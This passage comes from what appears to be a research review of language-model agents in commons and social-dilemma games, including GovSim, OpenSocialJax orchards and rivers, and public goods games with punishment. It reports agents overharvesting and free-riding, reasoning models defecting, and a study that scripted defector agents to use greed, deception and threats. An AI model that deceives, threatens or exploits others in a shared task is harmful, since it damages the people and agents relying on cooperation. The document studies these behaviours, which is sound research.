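In the benchmark, each user maximised its own service and valued a payoff one round later at 95% of a payoff now. These selfish users sustained the reserve. They ran it down only when they gave future payoffs less weight, and those runs resembled the language models' behaviour. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the models behaved "like impatient optimisers".

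This is better evidence than GovSim's that self-interest alone does not explain depletion, because it includes a selfish player that conserves. However, "impatient" describes the outcome, but not necessarily the agents' reasoning. An agent that cares about the future but misjudges how much three unseen neighbours will take could behave the same way. The paper calls the result a coordination failure, but it is a social dilemma in the sense used here because the agents' interests partly conflict.

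### Foresight, a moral norm or a number?

If agents fail because they do not ask "What if everybody did that?" before acting, prompting them to ask it should help. Moral philosophers call this reasoning universalization. Piatti and colleagues implemented it by adding a sentence to each agent's memory. When the lake is full, the sentence states that if everyone fishes more than 10 tons, the fish population will shrink next month.

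The sentence lengthened survival by four months on average and raised efficiency by 24 percentage points, excluding two cases that were already at the maximum. In the fishery, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude-3 Haiku went from never surviving to surviving every run. The effect was less reliable elsewhere. Of 14 models tested with the sentence, six survived all their fishery runs, but only two survived all their pasture runs.

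The sentence prompts the agents to ask a question and also gives them the answer, so they no longer have to calculate the limit or imagine what the others will do. Two results suggest that the number accounts for much of the effect. GPT-4o's groups had been underfishing, and the sentence raised their efficiency in the fishery from 59% to 98%. An appeal to restraint would be unlikely to make agents catch more fish. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without the sentence, but with it every agent caught exactly 10 tons every month.

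Inability to do the arithmetic cannot fully explain the problem either. Llama-3-70B gave the correct sustainable catch for the fishery every time when it was asked directly and told that everyone would fish equally, and 76% of the time without that hint. But when asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time, and its groups emptied the lake in the first month. The added sentence made all five runs last the year. Llama-3-70B could calculate the limit but did not apply it unless something in the prompt drew attention to it, which fits the foresight explanation quite well.

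There is less reason to think the sentence works as a moral norm, because it describes a consequence and doesn't state that anyone ought to hold back. Still, a model may have learned to read such a remark as a hint about how to behave. Both studies used the full sentence, so researchers could separate the possibilities by giving some agents only the question "What if everybody did that?" and others only the number 10.

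### Replications and changes of wording

Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishery experiment with eight of the original models, and each passed or failed as it had before. Among the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 passed with an efficiency of 99.5%, while GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models failed.

They also translated the prompts into Japanese, expecting that text from a more collectivist culture might encourage cooperation, but it did not. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months and GPT-4o-mini still lasted one, while GPT-4o lasted 11 instead of 12. DeepSeek-V3's efficiency fell to 71.5%, so the language may have made its agents more cautious without affecting whether they survived.

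Changing the story had a much larger effect. Curvo and colleagues kept the underlying mathematics the same but replaced the lake with a shared house that fills with rubbish, which agents must spend effort removing before the house becomes unlivable. Most models had failed in the fishery, but nearly all of them kept the house habitable for 12 months, including Llama-2-13B, which had emptied the lake in one month. Agents also proposed taking turns, which they had not done when fishing.

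The researchers suggest loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as one explanation. The models may also have learned a solution from human writing about housemates and chore rotas. Or they may tend to do a lot of whatever task they are given, which depletes the fish in a lake but keeps a house clean. In any case, a model that fails in the fishery may have no general tendency to defect.

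Even small additions to the prompt can change how agents behave. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* added a short passage to the GovSim instructions about how the agents regarded, trusted or influenced one another. In three-agent groups, entirely positive relations gave clearly better scores than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. More surprisingly, in 11 of 12 comparisons, stating that all relations were *neutral* gave lower scores than leaving the passage out. Piatti and colleagues tried not to push agents towards greed or restraint, but this result shows that even neutral-sounding words can affect what agents do.

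In groups that mixed models, capable agents could sometimes make up for weaker ones. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, all three runs lasted the year. The GPT-4o-mini agent took too much in the first month, then cut back when the others explained the problem. In one conversation, it said it had caught 20 tons because it thought this might help it get ahead. The DeepSeek-V3 agents sometimes caught less than their share so that the lake could recover. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted the year, and with three or four, none did, because the first harvest did too much damage. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent also failed, even though GPT-4-turbo did as well as DeepSeek-V3 when all the agents used the same model.

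### Deliberate defection

If researchers know that an agent is defecting on purpose, they can compare the result with collapses whose cause is unclear. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) created such cases by having one agent in each group of four follow a plan for one of six behaviours: greed, deception, threats, punishment, moving first to dictate terms, or panic buying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several plans, checked and ranked them, and revised the chosen plan after every turn.

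One of the greedy plans took 25 units every turn. If the other three agents each kept to 10, the stock at the start of successive months would be 100, 90, 70 and 30, and the fourth harvest would exhaust it. The others could prevent this only by cutting their catch to about 8 units each and letting the defector take three times as much. In practice, the scripted agent cut the survival rate of GPT-4.1-mini groups from 100% to zero and that of GPT-5-mini groups from 100% to 20%. Greed and moving first led to the fastest collapses. Groups lasted longest with the punisher, which overharvested only after someone else had broken its limit.

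Cooperative groups were perfectly stable for only two of the six models Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested, although they describe such groups as perfectly stable. Without a scripted defector, groups of Llama-3.3-70B agents survived in 20% of runs and groups of Mistral-7B agents in none. Deliberate defection can therefore destroy a group that would otherwise conserve the resource, but some groups exhaust it even when no agent is scripted to defect.

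The two kinds of failure can produce different levels of inequality. In the GPT-4.1-mini groups, the scripted defector raised the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.3. In the original GovSim experiment, Claude-3 Haiku's groups collapsed in the first month with a Gini coefficient of only about 0.09. Such a low coefficient makes a single exploiter unlikely, but all five agents could have been greedy or could have made the same mistake. GovSim also distributes scarce fish randomly when everyone asks for too much, which evens out the catches.

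Agents' stated motives don't reliably predict how a group will fare either. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) gave agents either altruistic beliefs, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or selfish ones, such as maximising their catch. When conditions left more time to adapt, selfish groups running on smaller models often survived longer than altruistic ones. Altruistic groups sometimes harvested too little and starved.

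### Where newer models stand

Models from 2025 and 2026 often do much better than most of those in the original study, though the studies changed the game as well as the models:

| Study | Change from GovSim | Share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | Four agents, none scripted to defect | GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 100%, Llama-3.1-405B 80%, Llama-3.3-70B 20% |
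| Borah | Four agents; stock left in the pool also pays | GPT-5, o3 and Llama-3.3-70B 100%, o4-mini 40% |
| Rehm | Each agent needs 7 tons a month; success means that nobody starves | GPT-5.4 Mini 100%, GPT-5.4 Nano 80%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60%, Claude Haiku 4.5 0% |

The second row comes from *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), where each unit an agent takes adds 1 to its payoff but lowers every agent's payoff, including its own, by 0.75, so the taker gains only 0.25. This weak incentive may be why GPT-4o-mini survived every run here, even though it emptied the lake immediately in the study by Curvo and colleagues. It may also be why Llama-3.3-70B scored 100% in one row of the table and 20% in another.

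Borah then made one of the four agents a "king", which chose after seeing what the other three had taken and could take everything that was left. GPT-5's survival rate fell from 100% to zero, while GPT-4o's stayed at 100%. So a model that conserves the resource when all agents have equal power may not do so when one has more.

Rehm's figures are for groups that could talk but not make laws, in a lake that could feed everyone. GPT-5.4 Mini's efficiency was exactly 70%, which corresponds to a group catch of 35 tons a month, or the 7 tons that each of the five agents needed to survive. Its agents seem to have settled on a number from the rules, much as GPT-4o-mini did with the universalization sentence. They were safe but left almost a third of the available fish uncaught. Most failures came from overfishing, but Mistral Large 3's groups never overfished. Their success rate was zero because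 they caught too little, and on average more than three of the five agents starved.

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in the more familiar way, emptying the lake after 2.6 months on average. Its groups exceeded the sustainable total every month, but their members took nearly equal catches, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.05. Across all of Rehm's runs, a single agent took more than the whole group's sustainable share in at most about 1% of harvests. The newer models that still empty the lake do so through several moderate catches that together exceed the sustainable total, so a check only for very large individual catches would miss the problem.

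## Does experience in an unfamiliar world teach agents to cooperate?

In GovSim, a group that empties its lake gets no second attempt. OpenSocialJax, the suite of test worlds with hidden rules, gives the same five agents five attempts at the same world, so they can work out what went wrong and change course. Guo and colleagues used it to test eight language models. With experience, nearly all of the teams got better at cleaning a river, but many agents also learned to leave the cleaning to others. In the orchard world, the agents that had been most careful learned to abandon their caution.

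### A river and an orchard

In OpenCleanup, agents score by eating apples, which grow only while the river is clean enough. Each attempt starts with the river fully polluted. The waste comes in five colours and three shades (dark, mid and light). Agents can clear only light waste, so they must first lighten darker waste one shade at a time.

An agent makes a cleaning tool from two pickups, and seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs work. One pair turns dark waste to mid, another turns mid waste to light, and the remaining five each clear light waste of a single colour. The program assigns these seven effects to the pairs at random. The first can go to any of 16 pairs, the next to any of the 15 left, and so on:

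16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10 = 57,657,600 possible rule sets.

The puzzle is smaller than this in practice, because one colour dominates the river in each episode. A team mostly needs three recipes: the two for lightening and the one that clears that colour. Those three can be assigned to the 16 pairs in only 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 ways.

OpenHarvest has six patches of apple trees. An apple starts unripe, becomes ripe, then overripe, and finally rots. For each of five apple colours, the program assigns a high, a middle and a low reward to the three stages before rotting. In one episode, for example, a cyan apple gave 1 point when unripe, 0.25 when ripe and 0.5 when overripe. The program separately assigns three regrowth speeds to these stages, so the stage with the highest reward may not have the fastest regrowth. Rewards and regrowth speeds can each be assigned in six ways, which makes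 36 combinations for each colour and 36⁵ = 60,466,176 possible rule sets for all five.

The prompts in both worlds describe the dilemma. The OpenHarvest prompt explains that after an agent eats an apple, the tree grows a new one only while other apples hang nearby, and that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the attempt. Trees whose apples rot recover on their own. The OpenCleanup prompt states that cleaning helps everyone and that apples go to whoever gets there first. An agent that strips a patch or ignores the river has therefore been told the consequences, but it still has to discover which tools work and which apples are worth eating.

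### Five attempts at the same world

Each team plays an episode of five trials of up to 400 steps each. The program resets the map between trials but keeps the layout and hidden rules. Agents cannot talk to each other. They are told to be self-interested ("Only the apples YOU eat count for you") and are rewarded accordingly.

The harness supplies much of an agent's memory. It records how each tool the agent fired affected the waste, or how much reward each kind of apple gave, and it summarises each finished trial. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a model can keep track of evidence on its own. The lessons about teammates that an agent writes in its notes are closer to the model's own conclusions, although the prompt encourages agents to write down what the others seem to be doing.

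Guo and colleagues first tested homogeneous teams, in which all five agents ran on the same model. Every model faced the same three draws of map and rules in each world. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but with so few draws, small differences may be due to luck. The models also ran with different settings. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had its step-by-step reasoning turned off because it had tended to run far too long.

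### Better tools, less cleaning

In the first OpenCleanup trial, most teams spent between a quarter and a third of their steps testing tools and needed about 60 to 70 steps to clear any waste. After that, testing nearly stopped and cleaning began much sooner. The middle columns of this table compare the first trial with the average of the other four:

| Model | Step at which the team ate its first apple | Waste cells cleared or lightened in first 50 steps | Total cleaning and returns, trial 2 to trial 5 | OpenHarvest points per agent |
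|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 157 → 47 | 7 → 37 | Cleaning slightly down, returns held or rose | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 145 → 74 | 6 → 18 | Both fell | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 209 → 179 | 4 → 15 | Both fell | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 142 → 94 | 3 → 16 | Both fell | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 299 → 188 | 6 → 10 | Both fell | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 237 → 153 | 1 → 21 | Cleaning slightly down, returns fell | 8.6 |
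| Qwen3.5-4B | 390 → 257 | 0 → 8 | Cleaning rose | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 170 → 75 | 6 → 21 | Cleaning steady, returns held or rose | 8.3 |

Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, but several then lost part of that gain. Forgetting cannot explain this, because the harness showed the agents the recipes throughout. Meanwhile, nearly every team came to rely on fewer agents for cleaning. In four teams, total cleaning and returns both dropped, which suggests free-riding more than a sensible division of labour. The exception was Qwen3.5-4B, whose agents were still learning to use the tools. They needed about 21 pickups to make each working tool, when two are normally enough.

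In OpenHarvest, every team ate the last apple before the trial ended. Even a perfectly cooperative team should do this shortly before the end, because the agents know that the trial ends at step 400 and that the orchard then returns in full. But seven of the eight models failed because they stripped the orchard early in every trial and did not make it last longer with practice.

Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard going for much longer, but this only partly explains its higher score. Dividing each model's return by its average points per apple gives about 16 apples per Claude agent and 14 per GPT-6-Sol agent. Claude's apples were also worth more, averaging 0.84 points against 0.73, and the two advantages contributed about equally to its lead over GPT-6-Sol. The other six models ate about as many apples as GPT-6-Sol but earned only 0.61 to 0.69 points per apple, so Claude's lead over them came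 more from picking apples at the right time than from making the orchard last.

Gemma 4 31B's teams kept cleaning the river across trials, as Claude's did, but in the orchard they earned less than any other model's. Three draws per world are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to call a model generally cooperative after testing it on one kind of dilemma.

### How agents learned to let others clean

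The agents' notes help explain why cleaning declined. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent wrote after the second trial that focusing on the orchard had worked well, because it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river. In the same trial, a teammate cleared 49 cells, spent 114 steps in or beside the river, and ate nothing. It wrote that it still did not know how clean the river had to be for apples to grow.

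Both agents could conclude that harvesting earns reward and cleaning doesn't. The harvester's 39 apples depended on its teammates' cleaning, but it could not tell this from its own score. The cleaner could not see that its work had helped anyone. The benefits of cleaning appear later, in another part of the map, and go to whichever agents are there.

The timing of the trials makes the lesson look even more convincing. One GPT-6-Sol agent noted that harvesting while others cleaned had brought it 44 apples in the second trial, up from 12 in the first. But by the second trial, its teammates already knew some recipes and could start cleaning at once. GPT-6-Sol teams ate their first apple at step 145 in the first trial and at step 74 on average in later trials. An agent that switches to harvesting at this point will see its score rise and may credit its own decision, even though much of the improvement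 came from the others' faster cleaning.

Guo and colleagues published a sample prompt that shows one GPT-6-Sol agent's experience over three trials. In the first, the agent fired eight times without clearing any waste and ate 10 apples. In the second, it watched one teammate lighten dark waste, another lighten mid waste and a third clear what was left, and it ate 15 apples. It concluded, "Let them clean while I harvest." By step 116 of the third trial, it had seen only four river cells cleared, it could see no apples, and all four teammates were in the orchard with it. It set off for the river to look for waste that its tool could lighten.

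This agent began free-riding partly because it had tried to clean and failed. Its free-riding was also conditional, since it went back to cleaning when the apples ran out. That fits the payoffs in OpenCleanup, where an agent benefits from cleaning only if too few others do it. But several agents can decide to leave the cleaning to others at the same time, and they don't discover this until the apples are gone.

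These notes are better evidence than explanations given after the fact, because the agent rereads them at every step and they can influence what it does. But agents don't always follow their notes. A GLM-5.3-Flash agent planned to collect a tool and clear part of the river in the third trial, then cleared nothing. The published notes are also only a selection, and Guo and colleagues did not run a version in which agents could see one another's scores, which would directly test whether hidden benefits cause the free-riding.

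Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, ran a related test in the original Cleanup, where the rules are fixed. A language model wrote one program that controlled all ten agents, then revised it three times based on feedback. The feedback was either the average reward per agent alone or that average plus measures of the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. The extra measures raised efficiency by 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although there were only three runs per condition and their ranges overlapped. In Gathering, where nobody has to clean, the extra measures made little difference.

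Gallego's explanation is that a low average reward in Cleanup can mean too few cleaners or too many, which call for opposite changes. When there are too few, apples run out early, so sustainability is low. When there are too many, the cleaners do the work while the harvesters eat, so equality is low. The agents in this experiment had no conflict of interest because one program ran them all and its goal was a high average reward. Even so, reward alone did not show how much cleaning was needed. An OpenCleanup agent has less information because it sees only its own score.

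### How agents learned that restraint is futile

In the orchard world, Claude's teams at first learned not to eat patches bare. After the first trial, one agent recorded that it and a teammate had eaten a cyan patch bare by step 64 and that the patch had stayed dead for the rest of the trial. It wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." The orchard lasted longest in the second trial.

The orchard then began to last for less time. From the third trial on, nearly all of the Claude agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile because the others stripped the patches anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

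The rivals were copies of the same model. Each copy may have been right that others would take any apples it left, but all five would have done better if they had all kept to the rule about the last three apples. They could not propose this to each other or find out that a teammate had written the same rule in its private notes. This is the main limit of a test without communication. The agents did not learn restraint without communicating, but one message at the start of the third trial might have been enough.

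The notes could also have made matters worse by reminding agents of earlier overharvesting. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar in much simpler games, in which two or three agents played up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, and agents that could see more cooperated less in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. For instance, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but 21% when it could see 80.

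To test whether the length of the record or its content had reduced cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of a game about trust visible but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in most of the models, so what agents remember about each other can reduce cooperation by itself. The models were mostly older and smaller than those in OpenSocialJax, and nobody has yet edited OpenHarvest notes in the same way. Such a test could show whether Claude's agents were reacting to their teammates' current behavior or had already given up on them.

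### One cooperative model among four others

Guo and colleagues also built a mixed team, in which Claude Opus 5.5 played alongside four other agents, one each on GPT-6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The results in the two worlds were opposite.

In the mixed team in OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning and its share of the work grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In OpenHarvest, the mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as the weaker models' own teams did, and Claude's score fell to the others' level. Claude still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving any to regrow, noting that "apples held back mostly go to others".

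The difference comes from whether other agents can undo what one agent does. If one agent clears a stretch of river, it stays clean until new waste appears, even if nobody helps, but any of the other four agents can eat an apple that one leaves on a tree. Suppose five equally fast agents would strip a patch in 40 steps. If one of them eats nothing, the other four still strip it in 50, so the agent that held back loses its share and the patch lasts only ten steps longer.

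Agents in the orchard world can zap a rival, which sends it back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps. In the older harvesting experiments of Perolat and colleagues, a similar beam with a 25-step penalty allowed the apples to recover. A Claude agent in the mixed team zapped the worst offender once or twice and noted that this had not stopped it. Twelve steps is only 3% of a trial, so one agent would have to spend much of its time on guard to protect a patch from four others.

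Guo and colleagues conclude that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good, but their records suggest that Claude had more help than this implies. In one of the three episodes, Claude's agent noted that three of its four teammates were lightening waste, which the measure of cleaning does not count, and that only one never cleaned. There was also no mixed team without Claude for comparison, and another model might have taken over the cleaning in Claude's absence.

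Claude's cleaning is not clear evidence of generosity either, because a selfish agent would also gain by cleaning if too few others did. Claude earned less than it would have among its own copies, but it could not choose its teammates. It could choose whether to clean, and with the team it had, cleaning may have been better even for its own score. Restraint in the orchard had no such selfish justification, and Claude gave up on it.

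The result also depends on how much cleaning the river needs. In a wider river, or one where waste returned faster, a single cleaner might never get the water clean enough for apples to grow. It would then put in the full effort and produce nothing, like a lone contributor in a collective risk game that needs three contributors.

### Earlier tests with fixed rules

Before OpenSocialJax, researchers had tried language models in Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of multi-agent test worlds with fixed rules. In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) put three agents in Melting Pot's apple-harvesting world and explained the rules to them. GPT-4 chose the actions, and GPT-3.5 handled most of the planning and reflection. The researchers told some teams to be cooperative and some to be selfish, and gave others no personality.

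The cooperative teams earned the least over ten simulations, and the teams without a personality earned the most. Mosquera and colleagues attribute this mainly to how seldom the cooperative agents attacked, even when an attack was the only way to stop a teammate from overharvesting. Being told to cooperate made agents less aggressive but not more careful with the apples, since personality made little difference to how often they went for the last apple on a tree. When there was only one tree, no team preserved it, although the cooperative agents kept it alive slightly longer.

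Information about a teammate had a clearer effect. In another version, the experimenters told the agents at the start that one of them, Pedro, was selfish and would harvest unsustainably. The other two then aimed 86% of their attacks at Pedro alone. The agents could therefore target a defector, but here the experimenters had identified it for them.

An instruction to cooperate had more effect on a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. To test for a social dilemma, Guo and colleagues gave its agents a short passage describing either a cooperative or a selfish goal. All-cooperative teams earned more than all-selfish ones in both worlds. In the ordinary runs, by contrast, experience left the agents cleaning less.

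In one earlier result, learning about others did lead to cooperation. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built a GPT-4 agent that writes down guesses about its partner's strategy, uses each guess to predict the partner's next move, and keeps the guesses that predict well. They tested it in a Melting Pot version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players walk around collecting tokens for cooperation or defection before they meet. Against partners that copied its previous move, the agent cooperated fairly consistently, forgave occasional defections and scored higher than every other method. Against partners that began by defecting but could be won over, it defected until they switched to cooperation, then cooperated too.

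The agent scored lower overall than the top performer, a reinforcement learner that collected tokens more efficiently, and it needed the rules of the game in its prompt. But unlike the OpenHarvest agents, it had a single partner whose behaviour depended on its own. Once it worked out that the partner would reciprocate cooperation, cooperating was in its own interest. An agent that spares an apple in OpenHarvest cannot rely on the four others to reciprocate, because they may not notice and any of them can eat the apple.

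## Does better reasoning, or training on reward, make agents defect more?

An agent that recognises a reciprocating partner, as GPT-4 did in the test by Cross and colleagues, gains by cooperating, but the same skill could lead it to free-ride when partners cannot respond. One hypothesis is therefore that models defect more as they get better at working out their own best move. In a single round of the public goods game, an agent always earns more by keeping its unit, so some models may contribute only because they have not done the calculation. The rival hypothesis is that better reasoning makes agents defect less, because they see what they would lose later by defecting now.

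Both predictions can hold for the same selfish agent. Suppose that in each round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator earns 5. The partner cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. If there is always a 99% chance of another round, a player that keeps cooperating can expect 100 rounds at 3 points each, or 300 points. A player that always defects can expect 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of 99 more, or 104. But if the chance of another round is below one half, defecting earns more. A good reasoner could therefore defect in short games and cooperate in long ones without any change of motive.

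### Thinking before a single decision

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested GPT-4o in a one-off public goods game with four players. Each player had 100 points to keep or contribute, and contributions doubled before the group split them, so a contributor got back only 50 of its own 100. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half.

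The prompt gave GPT-4o no goal and described future interaction as "uncertain". In one sample chain of reasoning, the last step was to consider the uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The model therefore introduced a goal in its written reasoning as well as doing a calculation. If its goal had been to maximise the group's total, the same calculation would have favoured contributing.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through many steps before answering. These are the shares of 100 trials in which each model cooperated:

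| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash → Flash-Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Extra reasoning does not always produce defection, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating when it reasoned. Models can also defect without reasoning, as DeepSeek-V3 mostly did.

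In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These figures appear to be the group's gain over keeping every point, which can reach 4,000. That reading implies cooperation rates of 98% and 19%, close to the rates observed. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o then cooperated less. With two agents of each kind, cooperation settled below 50%. The agents were not told beforehand about the later rounds, so o1 had little reason to protect its reputation at the start.

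### A public goods game with punishment

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game in which agents could punish free-riders. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members split it equally. In one group, members could then spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. With no punishment, each agent would end the round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

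When all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, an agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15.4 tokens. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, it loses 18, which makes free-riding a loss. But punishing costs the punisher a token, so each agent keeps more by leaving it to the others. Agents could not talk to each other, and their identification numbers changed every round, so they could not recognise a free-rider in later rounds.

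| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
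| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The four conventional models, at the top, all contributed more on average than the reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns. The conventional models reached high contributions and kept them up. In o1-mini's groups, contributions fell towards zero and agents left the sanctioning group. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed about 10 tokens whatever happened, while o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperating and defecting. Those last two had only one run each, while the others had five, so their swings may not be typical.

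The paper's subtitle, which says reasoning models "become free-riders", describes o1-mini well but not o3-mini at low or medium effort, which gave about half of what it had and rarely or never free-rode. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than o1-preview but earned less, so higher contributions did not always mean higher earnings.

In an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people who played the original version of this game contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. Every language model rewarded more often than it punished. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens in all. Rewarding therefore leaves the group with more tokens, but it does less to deter free-riders.

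The agents also explained their decisions, and GPT-4o classified the explanations. When explaining their contributions, the models whose cooperation rose argued for helping the group in 91.5% of cases, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. They argued openly for free-riding in 0.1% of cases, compared with 28.3% for o1-mini. One o1-mini agent, in the group without sanctions, wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". A Llama-3.3-70B agent wrote that contributing 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff".

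o1-mini's argument is right for a single round and Llama's is wrong, because in a group of seven each contributed token returns only 0.23 to the contributor. Rewards from others, which Llama also gave as a reason, could make contributing worthwhile, but part of its cooperation may come from a mistake about the payoffs. Over 15 rounds, however, o1-mini's reasoning led to a worse result. Its groups averaged slightly less than the 40 tokens a round they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished, while Llama's averaged 46.8.

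Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the game for these two models, with one run per variation. Llama kept contributing in every variation. o1-mini gave 7% of its tokens instead of 27% when the multiplier rose from 1.6 to 2.5, even though players lose less by contributing when the multiplier is higher. When the prompt described a community project, free-riding fell from 69% to 46% of o1-mini's decisions, but it still defected much more than Llama.

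### When partners can respond

Liu and colleagues more directly test the value of future rounds in games that vary how many past rounds agents can see. The prompt told agents to aim for long-term reward and gave a 99% chance of another round with the same partners. When agents could see no past rounds, Llama-3.3-70B contributed to the public good only 2.9% of the time. When they could see one, it always contributed, and GPT-OSS-120B's rate rose from 0% to 72.5%. Agents that cannot see past rounds cannot respond to what others did, so a repeated game gives them no more reason to cooperate than a one-off game does. Both models wrote out their reasoning with and without a visible round, so reasoning accompanied both near-total defection and high cooperation. Gemma-3-12B needed to see more rounds, contributing 0% of the time with one visible and 74% with two.

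Reasoning models may also overlook future rounds that the prompt has described. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested small open models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and found that reasoning models tended to favour immediate payoffs. A brief reminder to maximise the total across rounds made several of them cooperate more with partners who reciprocated. Conventional models often kept cooperating with partners who exploited them. A high cooperation rate can therefore hide a poor strategy, particularly when every partner in the test is friendly.

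A patient selfish agent also has reason to preserve a commons. This helps explain why stronger models generally did better in GovSim and why the strongest model in OpenSocialJax kept its orchard going longest, though it too stopped showing restraint. But repeating a game does not guarantee cooperation. In *CoopEval* (2026), both GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o often defected in the first round of some repeated games.

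Reasoning well also helps little if one agent can take everything and the others cannot stop it. When Borah gave one agent in four that power, models' scores on reasoning tests were only weakly related to how long the resource lasted, while the leader's extraction rate had a correlation of −0.93 with it across six models. Some of that correlation follows from the rules, since faster extraction depletes the resource sooner, but it shows why a group's average ability may not predict its survival well.

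### Moral reasons against higher payoffs

Models may also cooperate because they treat defection as wrong. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested this with MoralSim, which adds moral stakes to a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma and a two-player public goods game. In one story, two companies choose whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy. If only one does, it wins 75% of new users, but if both do, the scandal shrinks the market. The other stories involve business partners who report earnings under a contract, and companies that can make a cleaning product safely or cheaply. The prompts did not tell agents what to aim for.

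All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories than in a neutral version. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20.1% to 68.1%, and o3-mini's from 20.1% to 46.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 0.7% to 15.3%, and Qwen-3-235B's from 0% to 7.9%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 76.3%. Reasoning models had the two lowest rates, but o3-mini, also a reasoning model, cooperated more than two of the conventional models.

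Models cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when a poor payoff could end the agent's run. Most models cooperated most in the story about a business partner and least in the one about users' privacy, even though only the privacy and cleaning stories involved harm to outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players matters, since they were competitors in both of those stories.

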